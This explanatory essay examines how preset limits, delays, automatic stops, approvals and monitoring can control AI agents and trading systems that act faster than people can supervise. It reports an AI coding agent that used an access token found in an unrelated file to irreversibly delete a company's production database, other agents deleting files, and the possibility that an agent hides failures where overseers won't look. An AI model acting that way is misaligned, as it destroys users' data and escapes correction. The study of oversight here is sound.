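# Institutional controls for AI systems that act faster than human overseers can monitor

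## Why some automated decisions outrun the people responsible for them

An institutional control is a rule, procedure, record or body that constrains what an automated system does without a person watching each action. Preset trading limits and accident investigations are examples. The usual alternative is live supervision, where a person watches the system as it acts and can step in before the effect is complete. This works only if the person can react in time, and some systems now in use act too fast for anyone to do so.

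People can lose control of a machine that acts faster than they can understand it. Norbert Wiener (1960) made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. He granted that people can in theory correct the machines they make, but rejected the view that they always can in practice. Machines work faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so a person may understand what a machine was doing only long after it has finished, when even correct criticism is too late to be useful. Wiener gave the example of a driver who sees a danger and reacts, but by then the car may already have run into a wall.

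Supervisors may lack information as well as react too slowly. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used the example of locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles can be unable to stand because the body doesn't report its own position. Similarly, a supervisor can have a working off-switch but lack the information to use it in time. If a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also cited the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. The apprentice knows that something is wrong but has no counter-spell ready, and he might have drowned if he had needed to look one up in his master's library.

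Wiener also imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory isn't fast, but the owner's information arrives even more slowly. The danger depends on how fast the machine acts relative to how fast its owner learns that it should be stopped, not on the machine's speed alone.

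### The timing condition

All this reduces to an inequality. Live supervision can prevent a harm only if

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect < time to harm

where the time to harm runs from the start of the faulty action to damage that nobody can undo. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, describe oversight as a loop with much the same stages: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene. They add that the delay between the first visible cue and the failure limits what an overseer can do. It is the sum that has to fit. An alert supervisor with a slow off-switch fails as surely as a drowsy one with a fast switch.

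High-speed trading firms race to exploit small price differences between exchanges. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill found that the most common race lasts 5 to 10 millionths of a second. If a person takes a second and a half to notice something and press a key, at least 150,000 races of that length would fit end to end into that time. There was about one race a minute for each FTSE 100 share, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data cover 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in the autumn of 2015. They are old but unusually good, because they include failed orders, which show who lost each race.

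A stock price can crash before a person has time to react. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) counted 18,520 extreme price movements in stocks between 2006 and 2011, including crashes that lasted less than 650 milliseconds. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) reports that single large market orders set off 60% of such events in 2007 and 2008, and suggests that human traders may be one of the causes. A person may therefore be able to start one of these events but have no chance of stopping it. A run of faulty orders can also bring down a firm, as happened to the American broker Knight Capital in 2012.

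With vehicles the margins are narrower and the arithmetic is less obvious. Suppose an automated car travelling at 100 km/h fails to react to a stationary lorry 80 metres ahead. At nearly 28 metres a second, it will hit the lorry in 2.9 seconds. Suppose also that the person behind the wheel needs 1.5 seconds to notice, understand the situation and brake. The driver can brake before the impact but not soon enough to prevent it, because of the time braking needs to take effect, which is the easiest term to forget. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road, the car needs 55 metres to stop, so braking must begin within 0.9 seconds. The driver misses that deadline by 0.6 seconds and hits the lorry at about 55 km/h. An automatic brake that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops the car with more than 15 metres to spare.

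On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as browsers, code or payment systems) deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work in a test environment, it hit a problem with credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to send one delete command to the company's cloud host, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored on the same volume. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, far too late to stop it.

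Railway's programming interface used to carry out deletions immediately and irreversibly, although the same action in its dashboard had a 48-hour grace period, as Abdelwahab explained on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway then extended the grace period to the interface. If the same agent sent the same command under the new rule, Crane could take the same ten minutes and still cancel the deletion, because the time available to intervene has grown from nine seconds to two days.

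The time to harm depends on whose harm one counts. Railway eventually recovered the data, so strictly speaking the damage was never beyond repair. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know that, and on the Saturday morning people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of them.

### Too fast, too many, too hard

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how human control might fail, lists speed, complexity and the volume of decisions as separate factors that undermine direct review. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may not help with another.

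The PocketOS deletion happened too fast for human supervisors to stop, even if there had been ten more of them or they had been better trained. Failures this fast call for a limit set in advance, an enforced delay, or an automatic stop (a mechanism that pauses or shuts down a system when a preset condition is met).

Sometimes each action is easy to judge, but there are too many to review. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported on an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Anyone could have assessed a single deletion, but no one could have kept up with roughly 480 a second. People who review alerts can face the same problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a hypothetical incident at an AI developer in which monitoring software raises 5,000 flags and staff can review about 50 cases a week. Clearing the backlog would take nearly two years,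 during which the agents could keep acting and triggering more flags.

Volume can overwhelm a reviewer even when the system waits for an answer. According to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, the health insurer Cigna reportedly let its doctors deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, or 3,000 an hour. A doctor was formally responsible for every denial, but it is hard to believe that anyone examined them. Adding reviewers helps only in proportion to their number. With twice as many reviewers, the backlog in the 5,000-flag example would still last a year. Caps on how many actions a system may take before it pauses look more promising, as does sorting cases so that people review only the few with serious consequences.

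Other actions are too hard for a person to understand in the time available. Wiener's example was a checkers program of his day that learned from its own games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who programmed it, even though he had enough time between moves. In the PocketOS case, the delete command identified its target by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", and nothing in the command showed that the target held a live business's data. If the agent had asked for approval, a busy person might well have given it in good faith. The remedy is better evidence and more time: a plain statement of what the action will affect, a reviewer who knows the system, or a ban on actions that nobody can assess.

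These remedies can conflict. Pausing before every action solves the speed problem but worsens the volume problem, because each pause gives the same tired person another request to review.

### Where the person stands, and when the control works

Engineers and lawyers use three phrases to describe a supervisor's position. With a human in the loop, the system may not act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is positioned to stop individual actions, though people may still set limits beforehand and read records afterwards.

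The timing condition affects these arrangements differently. With a person in the loop, the time to harm starts only once they approve the action. This causes delay, and the person may face too many requests or approve ones they don't understand. With a person on the loop, the condition applies in full, so a supervisor whose four times add up to more than the time to harm is on the loop in name only. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* treats the interval before staff review an alert and pause the agents as a temporary, unintended handover of control, which seems right.

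One common proposal is to match the level of human control to the stakes. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose letting AI handle routine work such as data entry alone, requiring human supervision for tasks like content moderation, and leaving the final decision to people for surgical robots and weapons. This is sensible, but it grades actions by risk and ignores their speed. Emergency braking, for example, is a very high-risk decision that cannot wait for human approval.

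An action that can wait for approval need not hold up an agent's other work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that agents ask for confirmation only before high-impact actions, and that the surrounding software track which later steps depend on the held action so that the agent can carry on with the rest. This matters partly because an organisation whose approvals block all work will soon ask for fewer approvals.

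Controls also differ in when they take effect, and this matters more than terms such as "human in the loop". The PocketOS case includes an example of each timing.

| When it works | Typical controls | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Testing, narrow permissions, approval of high-impact steps | A token valid only for web-domain settings could not have deleted a database |
| During the action | Hard limits (preset bounds that block an action and that the operator cannot override on the spot), automatic stops, delays, live supervision | A 48-hour delay would have left time to cancel |
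| After the action | Event logs (time-stamped records of what a system received, decided and did), restoration, incident reports, investigations | Railway recovered the data, then changed its interface for every customer |

Controls that work beforehand don't depend on anyone reacting quickly, but somebody has to foresee the fault, or at least the kind of fault. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens did exist, but conceded that the set-up process steered people towards the broadest one. By both accounts, the token could do far more than the job required. Controls that work afterwards don't require foresight, because investigators know exactly what went wrong, but unless what was lost can be restored, that knowledge protects only people in future cases.

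Gaube and colleagues cut the subject a different way, by who does the overseeing. They distinguish three layers:

- Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before harm occurs. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing this.
- Systemic oversight looks across many cases and alters the system, the task or the organisation. A designer who sees accuracy drifting over time and retrains the model is doing this.
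- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

Every layer runs the same loop of monitoring and intervention at its own pace, and passes the problems it cannot fix to the layer above. One worked example, the automated insulin pump, shows why a single layer is not enough. The patient is the main real-time overseer but is often asleep when the pump adjusts the background dose. An alarm may wake the patient. If not, the correction is left to clinicians, who read weeks of glucose data and change the settings, and to the manufacturer, which updates the software.

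The researchers' template is useful for mapping oversight, but it is less clear that it improves anything yet. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and it exposed gaps, such as two overseers of a hiring system whose overlapping duties left responsibility unclear. They did not measure whether it reduced harm. Their definition of compliance oversight also includes real-time monitoring, which seems inconsistent with examples that rely on patient reports and scheduled audits. They acknowledge the central difficulty, that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of several interacting AI agents, and say such systems may need guardrails in place before anyone switches them on.

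### The problem reaches the office

Trading firms have used machines faster than their staff for years, with engineers and regulators to help. AI agents create the same problem for everybody else. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as already widely used to produce software, conduct business and handle personal errands. It opens with a trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, gave away a PlayStation and lost more than $1,000.

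Those mistakes did little damage and happened slowly enough for colleagues to watch. An agent with access to a company's working files can do more harm. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. Offices normally attach responsibility to particular moments, such as a signature or a handover between departments. Stanford Law School points out that an agent may combine several of those moments into one continuous sequence, and that the chance to intervene may have passed by the time a person sees the result.

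Small organisations are badly placed to oversee fast automated systems. An air traffic service has controllers to override a bad recommendation, safety engineers to find out why the system made it, and compliance staff with the power to suspend the system. At PocketOS, the founder raised the alarm with the host himself, then spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

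## How well people supervise fast automation

The timing condition assumes that the supervisor is paying attention. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. The observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more submarines as each watch went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council, reports that the Royal Air Force requested a study of the problem and that the psychologist Norman Mackworth turned it into a laboratory task.

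### Watching for rare faults

Mackworth's volunteers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps, and pressed a button whenever it made a double jump. The hand made about 12 double jumps every half-hour, and a watch usually lasted two hours, according to Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock*. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Later researchers found the same pattern in many other tasks. The decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

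Rest helps a great deal. Mackworth also ran the task as two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them, and performance recovered fully after the break (Shalev, 2022, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*).

People watching for signals often perceive them as well at the end of a session as at the start. In many experiments they detect fewer signals over time but also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they have started to demand more evidence before they respond. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that they may simply have learned how rare the signals are. Perception seems to decline mainly when signals are faint, events come quickly, or the watcher must hold something in memory. A fast stream of events makes people slower and less accurate even if the proportion of events that matter stays the same. Somebody reading an AI agent's actions as they scroll past faces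 a fast stream and has to remember earlier steps, so this is probably one of the harder kinds of watching.

The decline doesn't appear in every task. When observers monitored 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours, their performance fell little or not at all, though they still missed many signals. In another experiment, which used only three displays, performance began falling from the first signal. Nobody has fully explained the difference.

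### When the machine is usually right

Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Because the machine usually works, the operator gets little practice and gradually loses both skill and a detailed sense of what the machine is doing. When the machine does fail, the operator must first work out what is going on. Bainbridge argued this without running an experiment, but others have since measured parts of the problem.

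Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People can also make this mistake when the machine is silent, by assuming that no alert means no problem. Skitka and colleagues tested this in a flight simulation in 1999. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on AI coding tools, reports that when an automated aid failed to announce a problem, people using the aid missed 41% of such events, while people working without one missed 3%. The unaided group's low miss rate shows that people could detect the problems without an alert.

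The aid can still be useful, because the 41% covers only the events it failed to announce. If the aid catches 93% of events and people respond correctly to every alert, they miss 41% of the remaining 7%, or about 3% of all events, the same as people working alone. With a more reliable aid, they miss fewer events than they would without it. But they are still poor at catching the aid's own failures, which is usually a human supervisor's job.

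### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). An Uber employee was on the loop, sitting in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The sequence below comes from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

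| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
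| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and began a one-second pause before any emergency response | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

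The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without recognizing that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous locations, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver got no alert during the pause. After it ended, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision entirely, and otherwise it relied on the driver.

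The driver was streaming a television show. She looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

An attentive driver would probably have had just enough time to stop. The NTSB estimated that a driver watching the road would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and the car could stop in 2.1 seconds once the driver braked hard.

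The final alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a driver who relied on it to take control. When the system had warned the same driver about 19 minutes earlier that it was disengaging, she took control after three seconds, 15 times as long as the final alert gave her. That is only one measurement of takeover time (how long a driver needs to resume control), and she had no emergency to assess. Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, and the final alert is a good example.

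The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road, because of her phone, as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors:

- Uber assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and had no adequate measures against complacency.
- Arizona did too little to oversee the testing of automated vehicles.
- Herzberg, who had drugs in her system that can impair judgement, crossed outside a crosswalk.

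About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two employees to one. It had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in closed-track tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

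Uber's driver broke a clear rule. But she had completed that route 73 times in automated mode, and research the NTSB reviewed shows that people get worse at detecting a system's failures as they become rarer. Uber needed someone who could sit through hours of uneventful driving and still respond within a few seconds. In the board's view, "humans are very poor at this task". When testing resumed, Uber put two employees in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on.

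### Approving what AI agents do

Many AI agents instead ask for a person's approval before running a command. This removes the need for fast reactions, but people can still stop reading what they approve. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure doesn't show much by itself, because most of the requests are probably harmless. So Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when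 it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The human testers refused only six of the 116 commands that it let through. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89% to 89.6%.

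Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had nothing of their own at risk and may have read less carefully than someone guarding their own company's database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure would need a very large correction to indicate a dependable safeguard.

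Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work. An AI model also graded the sessions.

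Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of them were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching the work and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop").

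That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't mean that somebody caught a dangerous action. Users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but about one in a thousand runs for more than 45 minutes, and Mackworth's volunteers were getting worse at spotting signals well before that point.

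Across Anthropic's wider business, 73% of agents' tool calls (single actions such as running a command) appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers did.

People may also become more lenient over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about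 all code.

The researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation, with reviewers looking less carefully after a run of good experiences. This is uncertain because they did not measure whether the agents' code was improving, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of work makes people worse at it, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on Bainbridge's, and goes roughly as follows:

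1. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can review them, while the user is also trying to get a job done.
2. The user falls back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, have treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests.
3. By handing over the difficult thinking, the user gets less practice at it and becomes worse at judging the agent's work. Beginners may never learn to judge it at all.
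4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents, they may end up rewarding confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those make careless approval even easier.

They add a more worrying possibility. An agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could keep its failures there.

This position paper draws on other people's studies. There is good evidence for its claim that attention declines during a session, including Mackworth's work and Anthropic's experiment. There is less evidence for its claim that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill. The paper cites research on deskilling in several fields and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, but writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent. The paper describes the training loop as "potential".

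Employers should treat lapses in attention differently from loss of skill. Mackworth's volunteers recovered after half an hour's rest, so breaks may be enough to restore attention. A break won't restore a skill that someone has stopped practising. For that, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

Critics might say that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions and needs the user to authorise them partway through a changing plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Their doubt seems reasonable, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and the rise in interruptions among experienced users could be an early example.

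The paper argues that better explanations and logs would help but would not solve the problem, because users rarely read explanations closely, and explanations can be wrong or make people trust a system too much. A better display also cannot make up for a reviewer's lack of expertise or the fatigue of approving requests for hours.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary, as others expect. They add that training AI on the preferences of tired or over-trusting users could make matters worse.

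### Staffing a thousand agents

Even perfectly attentive reviewers would be expensive. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 agents, each taking 60 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action. The agents take 60,000 actions an hour and one reviewer can check 120, so the organisation needs 500 reviewers working at any moment. If each person reviews for 35 hours a week, it would have to employ 2,400 people to cover every hour of the week.

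One solution is to have software flag suspicious actions and show people only those. If it flags 0.5% of actions, people must review 300 each hour, which takes 2.5 reviewers on duty at any time, or 12 employees in total. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the software flags 90% of harmful actions.

| | Review everything | Review flagged actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per hour | 60,000 | 300 |
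| Reviewers needed at any moment | 500 | 2.5 |
| Harmful actions among them, per hour | 6 | 5.4 |
| Proportion harmful | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 55 |
| How often each reviewer sees a harmful action | Every 83 hours | Every 28 minutes |

Having software flag actions for human review makes supervision affordable and far less monotonous. But about 98% of the flagged actions are harmless, even though the software wrongly flags only one harmless action in 200. This base-rate effect occurs because harmless actions are so common that even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

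People generally detect fewer signals, and respond more slowly, when signals are rarer. Mackworth's volunteers saw a signal every two and a half minutes on average, and their performance still declined. These reviewers would wait 28 minutes between harmful actions. People also learn what to expect, and a reviewer who approved every flagged action without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

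The result depends heavily on how well the reviewers do. If they catch 90% of the harmful actions they see, the whole arrangement stops 81% of the harm. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it stops about 12%, and more than five harmful actions an hour get through. Real reviewers might do better than those testers, since they would know that software had already found something suspicious. The organisation can't tell how well its reviewers do from its staffing figures, which are the same in both cases.

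The organisation would do better to improve the flags than to hire more reviewers. If the software raised a tenth as many false alarms and still caught 90% of harmful actions, it would flag about 35 actions an hour, and roughly one in six would be harmful. One person could then spend about 100 seconds on each. Reducing false alarms often means missing more harmful actions, so the organisation would need to test whether this improvement is possible.

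The system must also hold flagged actions until a person decides on them. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a 30-second review would have been useless without such a hold.

### What helps supervisors

People seem to engage more when they have a meaningful decision to make and time to make it. Claude Code users approve nearly all individual commands, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. This shows that they don't approve plans automatically, but not that they are good at catching harmful ones, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

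Better signals help too. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people detected more signals when the signals were stronger, lasted longer (up to about four seconds) or came at regular intervals. People also did better when they could both see and hear a signal. In one experiment with sound pulses, a sudden increase in volume halfway through the session improved detection for the rest of it. The Tempe alert was audible, but it came far too late for a better signal to have helped.

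Practice can have lasting benefits. People who trained with frequent signals did better in later tests, even when signals were rare. In another experiment, several hundred practice trials made detection almost automatic, and performance no longer declined during the session. Such practice may help people catch faults that always look alike. It may help less with AI agents, because the same delete command can be routine in a test environment and disastrous on a live database.

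Organisations can plant harmless test cases among the real ones so that cases worth catching are less rare. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this mainly as a way to measure whether reviewers are still paying attention. A reviewer who missed a test would take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Planting cases might also improve attention directly. In the staffing example, ten planted cases an hour would take up about 8% of a reviewer's time and raise the number of cases worth catching from about two an hour to 12. The vigilance research gives good reason to expect a benefit, but an organisation should measure it before relying on it.

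Asking people to think before they approve is harder to get right. One method is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that such measures reduce over-reliance, but also that users tend to like these systems less. A confirmation box achieves little if people learn to click through it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) likewise argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an interruption helps only if it makes people engage with the decision.

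The largest measured improvement for AI agents came from having software do the routine checks. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This division of labour is sensible as long as those reviews are few enough for people to take seriously.

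Shi and DiFranzo recommend putting human checks just before an agent acts when the action is consequential or hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when other people will be affected. They examined the controls described in 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Forty clearly showed how agents use tools, but only six clearly showed where a person or policy could stop an action. Some developers may have such checks without describing them publicly, but a customer choosing an agent would usually struggle to find out.

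## Preset limits and automatic stops in financial trading

Financial markets have the longest record of controlling machines that act faster than their owners can monitor. They rely mostly on preset limits, such as the largest order a firm may send or the furthest a price may move. Software checks each order against these limits in a fraction of a second and can block it without anyone watching.

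### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), spent months reconstructing the events. They released their final findings on 30 September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

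The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 pm, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It completed the sale in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

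The algorithm's quota of 9% of trading volume was itself a preset limit, and normally a sensible one because it keeps a large seller from swamping the buyers. But a limit gives little protection if it is tied to a quantity that the fault inflates, in this case volume. High-speed firms were buying the contracts and reselling them to one another almost at once. In 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their combined holdings. If such trading doubles the volume from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the algorithm's quota also doubles, from 9,000 to 18,000, although no new buyers have arrived.

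By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the findings. Investors reducing their holdings had together sold about 80,000, while those adding to theirs had bought only about 50,000. Short-term traders were left with the difference and didn't want to keep it. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

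At 2:45:28, an automatic stop at CME, the Chicago exchange that lists the E-Mini, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. CME's software does this when the next trade would push the price outside a preset range. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover. The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51 as the price rose.

The five-second stop gave traders and their programs time to place new orders to buy, though it was too short for anyone to work out why the market was crashing. The stop didn't depend on knowing the cause, which people argued about for years. In 2015 US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large orders he never meant to fill, and he later pleaded guilty to that kind of manipulation.

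Individual shares fared worse because many trading firms had set their own systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together they took most of the buyers out of the market. CME had paused everyone in its market at once, whereas these firms paused one by one, leaving those still trading with few others to trade with. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

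### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the fault back nine years:

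1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order had been filled, and didn't retest the old code.
3. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server switched Power Peg back on. Without its counter, it kept sending orders that Knight had already filled.

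The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and more than 4 million completed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

Between 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account that held unmatched trades, but they couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from because the account collected them from several sources.

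Knight's main risk monitor raised no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to know them by heart. It also lagged in heavy trading. Most importantly, Knight hadn't connected it to order entry, so it could not have blocked an order however large the position became.

The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. This made the problem worse, because those servers then began running Power Peg too.

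Forty-five minutes was plenty of time for Knight's staff to disconnect the machine. They detected the problem early but tried to understand it before stopping it, and Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect. An automatic stop shortens the total response time in the timing condition because it reacts faster than people and doesn't wait for them to understand the problem.

### What a cap would have saved

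Over 2,700 seconds, Knight averaged about 1,500 trades and about $170,000 in losses per second. By the end, it had unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion of others, for a gross position of $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million of new exposure per second.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but hadn't linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. The table shows estimates of the position and the loss if trading had stopped sooner, assuming both grew at a steady rate.

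| Trading stops | Time elapsed | Trades | Gross position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the account's $2 million limit | 0.8 seconds | 1,200 | $2 million | $140,000 |
| At a firm-wide cap of $100 million | 41 seconds | 60,000 | $100 million | $7 million |
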